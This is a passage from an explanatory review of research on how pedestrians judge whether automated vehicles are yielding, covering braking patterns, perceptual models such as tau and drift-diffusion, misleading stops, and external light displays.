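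Sripada and colleagues tested much larger movements. They recruited 2,000 people online and kept the 1,104 who passed their checks, 475 of them from Venezuela. Participants watched animations of a small car with an empty driver's seat approaching at about 40 km/h along a lane five metres wide. The car either drove past or braked from 30 metres and stopped 8.5 metres away. In most videos it also shifted sideways by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres. For half the viewers it moved towards them if it was going to yield and away if it was not, and for the other half it did the opposite. Viewers held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross, and after each video they rated how intuitive the car's behaviour was.

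Moving towards the pedestrian worked better as a sign of yielding. The further the yielding car moved that way, the more people held the key and the more intuitive they found it. More than 80% of those who had seen this arrangement preferred it, while those who had seen the opposite one were split about evenly.

When the car did not yield, its sideways movement made little difference to whether people felt safe, so the test gives little support for copying drivers' reported habit of moving away in order to go first. A pronounced move towards the pedestrian did help when the car was stopping, but the Leeds drivers on average did not make one. An engineer who adopted that move would be inventing a signal, and would be copying only the drivers' general idea that a car's position carries meaning.

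Most people did not understand the signal. When Sripada and colleagues asked why the car sometimes steered to one side, about 34% correctly said that it showed whether the car would yield. Around 10% blamed a technical fault or a problem with the driver, and 7% thought the car was reacting to them or another pedestrian. In an earlier pilot with 630 people, which left out the question about intuitiveness after each video, only 7% understood. Telling viewers beforehand that the movement had a meaning, without saying what it was, made no clear difference. Sripada and colleagues conclude that pedestrians would need training, which would remove the main advantage of copying human drivers.

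A car 1.8 metres wide has only 60 centimetres on either side in a three-metre lane, so a shift of 1.2 metres would take it over the line. Moving towards the kerb while still at speed also brings the car closer to the pedestrian, who may step out before the braking is complete. Moving away avoids this risk, which is a good reason to keep that habit even if pedestrians learn nothing from it.

Moving sideways may work better as a signal to other drivers than to pedestrians. In *Communication via motion*, 34 drivers in a simulator passed an automated vehicle more quickly and crashed less often when it moved aside as well as adjusting its speed. Drivers have to steer around the other vehicle and need to know how much room it will leave them, while a pedestrian at the kerb mostly needs to know whether it will stop.

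### Whether the braking has to look human

Yang and colleagues recommend human-like movement partly because people tend to accept and trust robots more when they move like humans. Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested this idea on a Nissan test track in Japan. Twenty-four employees and interns stood in groups beside a zebra crossing while an electric car stopped in front of them from about 27 km/h. The car braked in one of four ways. In the first, a human braked naturally from 30 metres. In the second, the software braked evenly from 40 metres. The third imitated an impatient driver who stops suddenly from 15 metres, and the fourth imitated a driver who slows too much too soon and then creeps forward to the line. After each stop, the participants rated how much they liked it and whether they thought a human or a machine was driving. A safety driver always sat at the wheel with his hands out of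 sight.

Participants could not tell whether a human or a computer was driving. After the human's braking, 21 answers leaned towards automated and 19 towards manual, and answers for the other three versions were almost as evenly split. Some took the sudden stop for a rushed human, others for a computer that had noticed the crossing too late. Participants agreed much more about which braking they liked. They liked the sudden stop least and preferred the human's braking to the creeping version. There was no significant difference between the human's braking and the software's even braking. How much participants liked the car was almost unrelated to whether they thought a human was driving it (a correlation of 0.18), but closely related to how intelligent they found it (0.91). Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles do not have to drive like humans to be liked.

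This is fair, but with 24 participants the study could easily have missed a modest preference for human braking. The participants also worked for a car maker and may be unusually comfortable with machine driving. The experimenters told everyone not to cross, so the results show which stops people like to watch, not which ones they can act on. The two versions meant to represent human driving were also exaggerated. In the disliked stop, unlike the others, the car left its braking until the last 15 metres, which is close to what Tian and colleagues found when pedestrians did cross.

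Smooth braking matters when engineers use braking to convey extra information. *Uncertainty on Display (2025)* describes a test in which an automated vehicle showed pedestrians how confident it was through explicit messages or through its movement. People understood the messages consistently but found the movement harder to read when confidence was low, probably because the deceleration became irregular. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* proposes that a car should choose its movements for their effect on the pedestrian. This is riskier than it looks, because the pedestrian can't know why the car is moving that way and sees only odd braking.

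*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022), a French study, compared eight ways for a car to yield. The car braked evenly, hard and then gently, or gently and then hard, all based on observations of real drivers, or it made an emergency stop over eight metres. Each of these four styles ended either five metres or two metres from the pedestrian. Twenty people with an average age of 25 and 20 with an average age of 67 rated the safety of each stop from 0 to 100, both as a pedestrian in a headset and as a passenger in a moving simulator.

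The order of gentle and hard braking mattered little. All three ordinary styles scored above 80 with raters both inside and outside the car when it stopped five metres away, and people rated the longer distance as safer throughout. In the worked example, stopping five metres short instead of two would take only about 6% more braking and bring the car to rest 0.4 seconds earlier. Engineers therefore need not copy the exact curve of human braking for ordinary stops. People also do not seem to worry when a car brakes firmly at first and then eases off, at least when they are only watching.

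As pedestrians, older participants gave the emergency stop that ended five metres away 67 points, while younger participants gave it 51. As passengers, the older group rated the same stop 36 points lower, while the younger group's ratings barely changed between the two positions. Bellet and colleagues infer that older pedestrians have trouble seeing how abruptly a car is braking, which fits earlier findings that they have more difficulty judging the speed of approaching cars.

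The team included the gentle-then-hard braking style because it might be more comfortable for passengers, but the experiment did not ask passengers about comfort. The choice of style matters to them because they feel the braking, which pedestrians have to judge by sight. An engineer who asked only older pedestrians about the emergency stop might consider it acceptable, but those same people would object to it as passengers.

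## How pedestrians judge whether a car is giving way

A braking car and one holding its speed both appear to grow larger as they approach a pedestrian at the kerb. From that growing image, the pedestrian has to estimate when the car will arrive, sense whether it is slowing and decide whether to cross. Psychologists have modelled each of these steps mathematically, and their models help to explain why so many people wait until a car has almost stopped before crossing in front of it.

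### From a growing image to a time of arrival

People perceive that a vehicle is approaching only once its image grows faster than a certain threshold, according to *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Psychologists call this growth looming. A car 1.8 metres wide and 56 metres away takes up about 1.9 degrees of a pedestrian's view, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. If the car is moving at 50 km/h, its image grows by about 0.46 degrees per second. At half the distance, the image is twice as wide and grows four times as fast.

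The rate of growth does not show when the car will arrive, because a lorry far away and a small car nearby can have images that grow equally fast. Dividing the size of the image by its rate of growth does. Here 1.86 degrees divided by 0.464 degrees per second gives four seconds, which is the car's true time gap. The psychologist David Lee worked this out in the 1970s. Researchers write the ratio as τ (the Greek letter tau), and for a car that is still some way off it equals the distance *Z* divided by the speed *v*:

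τ = *Z*/*v*

A pedestrian can in principle judge the time gap without knowing the car's width, distance or speed, but people make systematic errors. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) reports that participants overestimated the time to arrival of a car travelling at 30 mph and underestimated it for a distant car at 5 mph. People would make these errors if they judged partly by distance, because a fast car four seconds away is much further off than a slow one.

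### Whether the car is slowing

As a car approaches, τ falls, and how quickly it falls shows whether the car is braking hard enough to stop. If the car slows at a rate *a*, the rate of change of τ, which researchers write as τ̇, is:

τ̇ = −1 + *Za*/*v*²

A car at constant speed has *a* = 0, so τ̇ is −1, meaning that its time to arrival falls by one second every second. To stop exactly at the pedestrian, the car has to slow at *v*²/(2*Z*), which gives τ̇ = −0.5. A car with a higher value will stop short of the pedestrian. τ̇ therefore depends on the ratio of the car's braking to the braking it needs. Half the necessary braking gives −0.75, and twice the necessary braking gives 0.

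The table applies the formula to the car from the previous section that braked immediately at 1.8 metres per second squared to stop three metres short of the pedestrian.

| Seconds elapsed | Speed | Distance | τ | τ̇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 km/h | 56 m | 4.0 s | −0.47 |
| 1 | 43 km/h | 43 m | 3.5 s | −0.46 |
| 2 | 37 km/h | 31 m | 3.1 s | −0.45 |
| 3 | 30 km/h | 22 m | 2.6 s | −0.42 |
| 4 | 24 km/h | 15 m | 2.2 s | −0.37 |
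| 5 | 17 km/h | 9 m | 1.9 s | −0.25 |
| 6 | 10 km/h | 5 m | 1.8 s | +0.16 |
| 7 | 4 km/h | 3 m | 3.2 s | +4.6 |

This driver gives way from the first moment, yet τ falls for nearly six of the 7.6 seconds the car takes to stop. A pedestrian who judged by τ alone would see the chance to cross get steadily worse. τ̇ is more helpful, since it is nowhere near −1 even at the start. But for several seconds it stays close to −0.5, the value for a driver who brakes 6% less firmly and stops level with the pedestrian instead of three metres short. The evidence becomes obvious only in the last two seconds.

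With steady braking, τ (the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed) starts to rise when the car is twice as far away as it will be when it stops. If the car will stop three metres short of the pedestrian, τ starts to rise only when the car is six metres away. If the driver aimed to stop ten metres short, the car would have to slow at 2.1 metres per second squared, and τ would start to rise at 20 metres, after 3.5 seconds of braking. This may be why stopping short works as a cue that a car is giving way. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), which models crossing as the best choice a person can make from a noisy view of the road, lists the effect of stopping short among four patterns that any account of pedestrian behaviour should reproduce.

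The late driver in the previous section has a τ̇ of −1 during the 1.5-second wait, which jumps to −0.45 when they brake at 3 metres per second squared. That is almost the same as the early driver's −0.47, although the late driver brakes much harder, because the extra braking only makes up for the distance covered during the wait.

People can also miss gentle braking. Trommler, Ackermann and Krems, in *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users*, showed 62 people online videos of an approaching car that either held its speed or braked at 1.5 or 3.5 m/s². People detected the gentler braking poorly when the car started at 40 km/h, and better when it started at 20 km/h.

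### Taking a slow car for a yielding one

Tian and colleagues tested pedestrians' actions and beliefs separately. Their 30 participants first went through 1,080 trials in which they could cross in front of the car. They then watched clips of the same approaches, each ending at one of four points, and made 2,160 judgements about whether the car was stopping for them or passing.

People were more likely to say "stopping" when τ̇ was higher. Early braking was still easier to judge than late braking when τ̇ was about the same at the end of the clip, so how long people saw the car slowing seems to matter too.

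The most important result for automated vehicles is that people often thought a car was stopping for them when it never slowed down. When a car approached at a constant 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% of people said after the first clip, which lasted 1.4 seconds, that it was stopping for them. When the same car started three seconds away, 65% said so after one second. People corrected the mistake after later clips, but they kept treating low speed as a sign of yielding, whether or not the car yielded.

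The 65% is weaker evidence than the 90%. Each person judged each clip once, so 65% is about 20 people out of 30, and people who had no idea still had to choose one of two answers. Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the same experiment, combined each answer with the person's confidence in it. For the first clips of constant-speed cars, the belief that the car was stopping averaged about 50% across all speeds and gaps. That suggests a good deal of guessing, although the average also hides the difference between slow and fast cars.

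People's decisions to cross also didn't always match their beliefs about whether the car was yielding. Hardly anyone crossed in front of a constant-speed car that started three seconds away. With a six-second gap, many people crossed before any braking was visible, and they did so about as often whether or not the car was going to brake. Across the three driving styles, they crossed early in 94 of 180 trials when the car started at 25 km/h, 112 at 40 km/h and 125 at 55 km/h. They were therefore most willing to cross in front of the fastest car, even though they were least likely to think it was stopping. Tian and colleagues infer that people who see a long gap decide by its size, and consider whether the car is yielding only if they don't cross at first.

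Misreading a slow car does little harm while the car is far away. After the first clip, the slow car that most people misread was still 32 metres and 4.6 seconds away, and a pedestrian needs only about 3.2 seconds to cross the lane. The risk comes when the car is close and then speeds up. For example, an automated car might be crawling at 10 km/h, 15 metres from the pedestrian, while its software looks for a place to drop off a passenger. At that speed it would take 5.4 seconds to arrive, so both the gap and the low speed encourage the pedestrian to cross. If the car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it arrives in 2.7 seconds, which is less time than the pedestrian needs to cross.

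A car that slows for some other reason can mislead pedestrians in the same way. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, pedestrians crossed in more than half of the trials in which an automated vehicle was slowing for traffic lights and not for them. Tian and colleagues advise developers to avoid approaching pedestrians at a constant low speed. This advice is awkward for engineers because creeping forward is an obvious way to make a vehicle cautious when its software cannot predict what a pedestrian will do.

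### Adding up evidence until it is enough

Evidence accumulation models, also called drift-diffusion models, are widely used in psychology to explain both what people decide and when. They assume that a person adds up noisy evidence moment by moment and decides when the total crosses a threshold. The drift is the average rate at which the evidence builds up. It stays constant in most laboratory tasks, but on a road it changes as the car moves.

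Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, wrote the pedestrian's version like this:

d*A*/d*t* = −α*A* + *s*(*t*) + noise

Here *A* is the accumulated evidence for crossing, α is the rate at which old evidence fades and *s*(*t*) is the evidence arriving now. The pedestrian sets off when *A* passes a fixed threshold. The incoming evidence depends on an adjusted time to arrival:

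adjusted time = τ + 0.75(*Z*/*v*₀ − τ) + 0.59(τ̇ + 1)

The middle term accounts for distance through the time the car would take to cover it at a typical speed *v*₀, which the team set at 50 km/h. The last term increases the adjusted time when the car is visibly braking, and it is zero at constant speed. Evidence builds up in favour of crossing when the adjusted time is above 1.64 seconds, and against crossing when it is below.

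The numbers come from an experiment in which 20 people in virtual-reality headsets stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button to cross. For the car in the table, the adjusted time starts at 4.3 seconds, so a pedestrian may well cross at once. It then shrinks along with τ, falls below 1.64 seconds shortly after the fourth second and stays there for about two seconds. By the seventh second, when the car is almost stationary, the adjusted time is back to 4.3 seconds. People cross either early or late because the evidence for crossing is strong at the beginning and end but weak in between.

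Pekkanen and colleagues found this two-peaked pattern in their participants, and Tian and colleagues found it with the six-second gap. Gustav Markkula, the senior author of the modelling study, says in the University of Leeds' *Making self-driving cars human-friendly* that pedestrians often feel quite uncertain whether a car is yielding, and often wait until it has almost stopped.

Slowing down also lengthens τ, so people could respond to a braking car through τ alone, without noticing that it was braking. But when Pekkanen and colleagues removed the braking term, their model predicted later crossings than the real ones. People were therefore responding to the slowing itself, which the researchers treat as a kind of intent recognition. That may go too far, because a person can see that a car is slowing without having any view about why. This is how a car that slows for traffic lights misleads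 people.

The model also worked fairly well outside the experiment that produced it. The team kept all but one of its existing settings and applied it to 40 people who walked between two cars in the Leeds simulator. For yielding cars, its predicted average crossing times were off by 0.44 seconds, close to the 0.47 seconds in the first experiment. The model needed one more setting to account for trials in which the yielding car flashed its headlights. A flash had about the same effect on pedestrians as an extra 0.94 seconds of time to arrival.

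The model's account of how people add up evidence is less convincing. With the fitted value of α, accumulated evidence halves roughly every 0.4 seconds, so the modelled pedestrian acts only on the last second or so. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation Tian and colleagues favour, that people read early braking better because they have been collecting evidence for longer. But a different α with a different adjusted-time threshold would match the crossings almost as well, so the experiment cannot show how long people remember what they have seen. The model also has some pedestrians crossing at short gaps where almost no real person did.

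*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed reaction time or a fixed threshold, but accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds. In one of those comparisons, Pekkanen's model, reused without refitting, matched pedestrians' behaviour in fewer conditions than a model in which people respond once a visual cue is strong enough. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data. Of the 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review, which is a reason to take its doubts about the models more seriously than its praise.

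### Believing that the car will stop

Tzigieras models the pedestrian's belief instead of the moment of crossing. The starting point is Bayes' rule, which shows how a belief should change with each new observation. In this version the pedestrian begins with a 50% belief that the car is stopping. After each observation, the new belief is:

P(stopping | all observations) = P(new observation | stopping) × P(stopping | earlier observations) ÷ P(new observation | earlier observations)

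Suppose a pedestrian expects τ̇, the rate of change of the car's time to arrival, to be around −0.5 if the car is stopping and around −1 if it is not, and that readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the pedestrian starts out 50% sure that the car is stopping, a first reading of −0.47 raises that belief to 83%, and a second of −0.46 raises it to 96%. If the car instead keeps a constant speed, two readings of −1 lower the belief from 50% to 6%.

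An ideal observer like this would never mistake a slow car for a yielding one. Any car at constant speed has a τ̇ of −1, whether it is doing 25 or 55 km/h, so the observer's belief that the car is yielding should fall equally fast at either speed. Tzigieras found that this model did poorly with constant-speed cars for that reason, so people must be using something besides the braking they see.

The thesis proposes that pedestrians also work out what would suit the driver best, and expect the driver to do it. That could explain the mistake with slow cars, since a driver doing 25 km/h loses less time by stopping than one doing 55. A model based only on this reasoning reproduced most of the effects of speed and distance but was wrong when the car had almost stopped. A model that combined observation and expectation matched the participants' average beliefs almost perfectly, and did so again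 in a second experiment with new speeds and new ways of braking. Averages are easier to predict than individual beliefs, but predicting beliefs about new manoeuvres is a harder test than most of the models in Bontje and colleagues' review have undergone.

Bayesian updating is also a way of adding up evidence. If the pedestrian's belief is written as odds, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds with each observation, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The two approaches differ in what the evidence is about. In the model by Pekkanen and colleagues, it favours or opposes crossing, and the pedestrian needs no opinion about the driver. In the thesis, it concerns what the car is going to do, and the model does not predict when anyone steps off the kerb.

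The two models differ on how people respond to a slow car at constant speed. The formula from Pekkanen and colleagues treats a car six seconds away as if it were only 3.8 seconds away at 25 km/h, because it is close, and 6.5 seconds away at 55 km/h. The slow car should therefore put people off crossing, whereas on Tzigieras's account people are more likely to believe that it will stop. Tian and colleagues observed both effects in the same participants, so each model seems to describe a different part of the decision. According to Bontje and colleagues, *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* tested many combinations of psychological mechanisms, and only versions with both Bayesian perception and accumulation reproduced the two peaks in crossing times.

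### Hills, rain, lorries and age

Judgements also depend on the surroundings. In *Pedestrian Profiling Based on Road Crossing Decisions* (2025), Sachita Shahi and colleagues asked 281 people how willing they would be to cross the road in 16 written scenarios. In each, an automated vehicle approached at constant speed. It was a small car or a lorry, 40 or 80 metres away (about three or six seconds at 30 mph), travelling uphill or downhill, on a sunny or a rainy day. People marked their answers on a scale scored from 1 to 20.

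People were most willing to cross in front of a small car coming uphill from 80 metres away in sunshine (average 13.5) and least willing in front of a lorry coming downhill from 40 metres away in the rain (average 6.0). Gradient, weather and distance all had large effects, and vehicle type had a medium one. The gradient result contradicts the paper's first hypothesis, that people would be more willing to cross when the vehicle was coming downhill, although the paper reports it as support. The result itself is clear, and vehicles moving downhill again made pedestrians more cautious in *Over time and under pressure*, a follow-up in virtual reality with 30 people.

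That caution makes sense, because a vehicle needs more distance to stop on a downhill slope. William Payre, who worked on the study, told Coventry University (2025) that people were drawing on their own experience of steep roads, not on anything about automation. The size of the effects is less certain than their direction, because participants read a sentence and looked at a picture and didn't have to spot a slope or judge a moving car. Each person also answered all 16 versions, which makes it obvious what the researchers were varying.

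Pedestrians treat lorries and cars differently, so they cannot be relying on τ alone, because τ does not depend on width. At the same distance and speed, a lorry 2.5 metres wide has a larger image than a car, and that image grows about 40% faster, but the ratio of image size to growth rate is the same. Pedestrians may be responding to how fast the image grows, or they may think that a lorry would hurt them more. How a vehicle's size affects people's ability to see it braking is unclear. Trommler and colleagues describe earlier video experiments by Ackermann and colleagues in which people detected braking best in medium-sized vehicles when it began early and in large ones when it began late. Daylight made no significant difference in those experiments.

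Age had little effect in these studies. The Coventry survey found no significant effect of age or gender on willingness to cross. In Trommler and colleagues' experiment, people aged 30 and over spent 0.04 to 0.1 seconds longer than younger people on parts of the response other than decision-making, such as pressing the button. But neither study is a good test of old age. The survey used written scenarios, so respondents didn't have to judge an approaching car, which Bellet and colleagues found difficult for older people. The experiment's older group included everyone aged 30 and over.

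Distraction may matter more. *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing* (Ma, Yan and Ma, 2026) studied people making crossing decisions on a computer under mental load. In the best-fitting model, load weakened their response to the evidence. A car that an attentive pedestrian can only just read may therefore be unreadable to a distracted one.

### Which braking people can read

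Braking is easiest to recognise when it begins early and is harder than the car needs to stop at the pedestrian. Starting early gives people time to notice the braking before they have to decide. The extra braking raises τ̇ clearly above −0.5, so τ begins to rise while the car is still some distance away. Both are needed, because hard braking that begins late may only just stop the car in time, and early braking that is too gentle can go unnoticed, as it did for many of Trommler and colleagues' viewers at 40 km/h. Aiming to stop well short of the pedestrian combines the two, and in the worked example this takes only 0.3 metres per second squared of extra braking.

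Human drivers do not give this signal reliably. The Leeds drivers who gave way braked firmly, but often late, and many others barely slowed. On real roads, *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* followed 284 vehicles up to the moment when a pedestrian stepped into their path. Only 34% of the drivers had slowed enough by then for the time to arrival to increase. Some of the other pedestrians probably had a long gap and did not need the driver to slow. But an automated vehicle that braked like the average driver would often give the signal after the pedestrian had already decided.

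## Stops that pedestrians misread, and external displays

A car that slows as it approaches a pedestrian may be giving way, but it may also be joining a queue, looking for an address or reacting to something its software cannot identify. These can look alike from the kerb. Once the car has stopped, the pedestrian learns nothing more from its movement until it sets off again.

### Stopping without giving way

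In *The Halting problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed from the back seat while trying out self-driving cars. They used YouTube because companies keep most information about how their cars perform on the road private.

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there was no marked crossing. A car slowed, and both adults waved at it to drive on. Instead it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family started to cross, the car moved off too, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The passenger wound down the window and shouted an apology, explaining that the car was self-driving.

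Most drivers would have accepted the family's wave and driven on. A driver who stays stopped for 11 seconds after a wave normally means to wait, so the family had good reason to think the car was waiting for them. Its software, however, had not decided to yield.

A stopped car can also become dangerous quickly. If it stands 3 metres from a pedestrian's path and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the path in 1.7 seconds, about half the time a pedestrian needs to cross a lane. While the car is stationary, τ, its distance divided by its speed, is infinite, so the pedestrian gets no warning from its motion.

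Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, reports that stopping was the cars' most common response to an unusual situation in the recordings. A slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way junction could be enough to make them stop. Brown attributes the stops to software that sorts what it detects into broad categories such as "pedestrian", misses differences a driver would notice, and defaults to stopping when it cannot tell what to do.

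The videos cannot show how often this happens, because people choose which drives to upload, and the software has changed since 2023. But in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown still describes social interaction on the road as something computers struggle with. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) calls for rethinking the minimal risk condition, which is the state, often a stop, that an automated vehicle falls back to when it cannot carry on.

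Brown would solve this by improving how the cars move. With Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, he identified five elements that drivers combine to make offers, accept them or show urgency: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Other researchers would add lights or messages to the outside of the car.

### Slowing for someone else

Pedestrians can also misread a car whose software is working correctly. In the Leeds experiment *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, 30 people aged 20 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and stood beside a single lane 4.2 metres wide. Two cars waited at a red light 34 metres to their left, and two more approached from the right at 30 mph, three seconds apart. As the first of these passed the participant to join the queue, the second began to brake from 40 metres away.

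In 24 of every 30 trials, the second car braked at 2.43 metres per second squared and stopped three metres short of the pedestrian. In the other six, it braked at 1.52 metres per second squared and drove past towards the queue. The formulas from the previous section show that the car looked similar in both cases. A τ̇ above −0.5 means that a car will stop before it reaches the pedestrian.

| Seconds of braking | Yielding car: speed, distance, τ̇ | Queueing car: speed, distance, τ̇ |
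|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 km/h, 40 m, −0.46 | 48 km/h, 40 m, −0.66 |
| 1 | 39 km/h, 28 m, −0.44 | 43 km/h, 27 m, −0.71 |
| 2 | 31 km/h, 18 m, −0.40 | 37 km/h, 16 m, −0.77 |
| 3 | 22 km/h, 11 m, −0.30 | 32 km/h, 7 m, −0.87 |

The queueing car reached the crossing point after 3.8 seconds, still travelling at 27 km/h. A pedestrian who set off as soon as the gap opened needed about three seconds to cross, so they were safe whether or not the car was stopping. One who waited 1.5 seconds, decided the car was stopping and then stepped out would still be in the road when it arrived.

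Everyone crossed when the car yielded. When it was queueing and showed no lights, people crossed in 57% of trials, but most of them started while it was still more than 39 metres away and had not relied on its braking. Crossings that started when the car was 6 to 39 metres away are more informative because the pedestrian had already seen it slow down. These happened in 21% of trials with the yielding car and 11% with the queueing car. People could therefore partly tell the two apart, but they still sometimes stepped out in front of a slowing car that was not going to stop.

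The researchers repeated the trials with two kinds of light. In one set, the car flashed its headlights three times, as many British drivers do to let someone go first, although the Highway Code does not accept the signal. In the other, a cyan band around the windscreen pulsed slowly. In both sets, the light came on whenever the car began to brake, whether for the pedestrian or for the traffic lights, and the researchers did not tell participants what it meant.

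| Share of trials | No lights | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding car: crossed when it was 6–39 m away | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Queueing car: crossed when it was 6–39 m away | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Queueing car: crossed at any distance | 57% | 54% | 57% |

Flashing headlights did not lead more people to cross in front of the queueing car overall, but they did lead more people to cross late, when the car was already close. The car hit a pedestrian 14 times, and 11 of those collisions came with flashing headlights. That is a collision in about 6% of the queueing trials with that signal and under 1% of the others. Five people accounted for all 14 collisions. The analysis excluded a sixth person, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 queueing trials. So most people did not follow the headlights blindly, but a few did so repeatedly.

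The headlight flash and the light band came on at the same moment, but only the flash changed what people did. Participants already knew the flash from ordinary traffic and had never seen the band. When a vehicle copies a driver's signal, people therefore understand it at once, as supporters of copying expect. But they also carry over their usual assumptions about the signal, including that a flash is meant for them.

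People adjusted with practice. Nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened in the first two queueing trials of a set. As the trials went on, people also started later in front of yielding cars that showed lights, and earlier in front of those that did not. This makes sense, because a light that comes on for every kind of braking doesn't show whom the car is braking for. The researchers cite a similar pattern among drivers. In Malaysia, where indicators are less reliable, drivers rely more on movement to judge each other's intentions than British drivers do.

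### What a display can add to braking

Both lights are external displays, which are lights, symbols or text on the outside of a vehicle meant for other road users. Researchers call these external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs. A status display shows only that software is driving, usually with a steady light. An intention display shows what the vehicle is about to do, and some designs also show that it has detected the pedestrian. An instruction display shows what the pedestrian should do. In *Pedestrians' intent to cross in a fully autonomous vehicle environment*, the vehicles showed 60 participants the words "Cross!" or "Stop!".

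*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers mostly advise against displays that tell pedestrians what to do. The Highway Code likewise tells drivers not to wave or flash their lights to invite people over a crossing. Even if the vehicle waits, a cyclist coming up beside it may not.

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, compared a status display with an intention display on a real vehicle. At a test track in Braunschweig, Germany, 43 people crossed in front of an electric van that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden driver. A cyan light band under the windscreen was off, steady or slowly pulsing, which meant the van was yielding. The van approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres away, braking either early (from 27.5 metres, at 1.73 m/s²) or late (from 20 metres, at 2.77 m/s²).

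When the light band pulsed, people set off earlier and found the van safer and more trustworthy than when the band was steady or off. Even with the pulsing light, they felt safer and trusted the van more when it braked early.

The size of the time saving is hard to judge. The light always began pulsing when the van was 27.5 metres away, but in the late-braking trials the researchers measured response times from the start of braking, at 20 metres. At 30 km/h, the light had therefore been pulsing for 0.9 seconds before timing began. The display was also never wrong. The van drove past in two of each person's eight trials, always with the light off, and the researchers had explained the signals and let participants practise with them, so participants could safely respond to the light alone.

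Earlier trials that Lau and colleagues describe gave mixed results on whether displays make pedestrians set off sooner. In one by Loew and colleagues, pedestrians set off significantly earlier with an intention display. In one by Faas and colleagues, a display made them feel safer and trust the vehicle more, but did not significantly change when they set off. In a simulator study by Dietrich and colleagues, the type of display did not affect when people set off, but explaining the displays did. Displays seem to improve how people feel about a crossing more reliably than they speed it up.

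The gains in confidence may also grow with experience. Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) tested 24 people in virtual reality in Germany and 28 online in Germany and the United States. Repeated encounters with displays raised trust, understanding and perceived safety, and made crossing less mentally demanding. The effects were similar in both countries, though the American participants tended to take more risks. Both groups were small. Lee, Madigan and colleagues note in *Crossing in the dark* that much of the research on displays has concentrated on younger pedestrians, and their own experiment tests older people crossing at night.

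A status light, which shows only that software is driving, helps pedestrians much less. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested displays on cars and buses and found that a steady light made pedestrians more confident in front of a bus but less confident in front of a car. A pulsing light made them feel safer and start crossing earlier with both. People waiting to cross mostly need to know whether the vehicle will stop, and they can't learn that from a status light.

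### When the light and the car disagree

Displays are most dangerous when they signal a stop that does not happen. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a simulator that projects the street onto the walls of a room. Participants first met a series of vehicles with accurate displays. When a display then signalled yielding on a vehicle that did not yield, about 30% of participants collided with the vehicle, according to the summary in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*.

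A light signaling that a car is stopping could outweigh the evidence of the car's visible motion. In the previous section's example of Bayes' rule, two glances at a car holding its speed cut a pedestrian's belief that it was stopping from 50% to 6%. Suppose the pedestrian has learned that the light is 50 times as likely to appear on a car that is stopping as on one that isn't. Seeing it then raises the belief from 6% to about 76%, although the car has not slowed. The more reliable displays become, the more weight a sensible pedestrian will give them, so a rare fault could do more harm on a street where displays nearly always work than on one where people have learned to doubt them.

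Some people notice the contradiction and become wary. *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics* (Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl, 2024) examined how light signals that agree or disagree with the vehicle's movement affect crossing, trust and feelings of safety. In the tests that DLR describes, pedestrians felt unsafe when a vehicle signalled that it would stop and then carried on, and they rated this mismatch especially badly. This reaction protects people who are still watching the vehicle's movement, but not someone who saw the light and has already stepped out.

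An unlit display can mislead pedestrians too. Once they learn that a lit band means a car is yielding, they may take an unlit one to mean that it is not. They could then hesitate in front of a yielding car whose display has failed, or one that never had a display. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* notes that very few studies have looked at how unlit displays affect pedestrians, and begins to study the question with a video experiment.

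### One display and several people

Most experiments put one pedestrian in front of one vehicle, but on a busy street everyone on the pavement can see a yielding light, including people the software has not detected. A driver's wave is also ambiguous in a crowd, but the driver can point or look at one person. Large and colleagues note that critics often fault eye-shaped displays for addressing only one pedestrian at a time, but rarely make the same complaint about human drivers.

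Displays can also mislead pedestrians when several vehicles are present. On a road with two lanes in the same direction, a pedestrian may see the nearer car signal that it is yielding and walk out in front of it into the path of a car in the second lane. The nearer car's display was correct, but it applied only to that car. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explores linking the displays of neighbouring vehicles. Wilbrink and Oehl, in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, compare lights on the vehicles with messages in augmented reality, which overlays images on what the pedestrian sees. Both approaches need more coordination than a light on a single car, and augmented reality would help only people with the right equipment.

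### A face on a car in Nottingham

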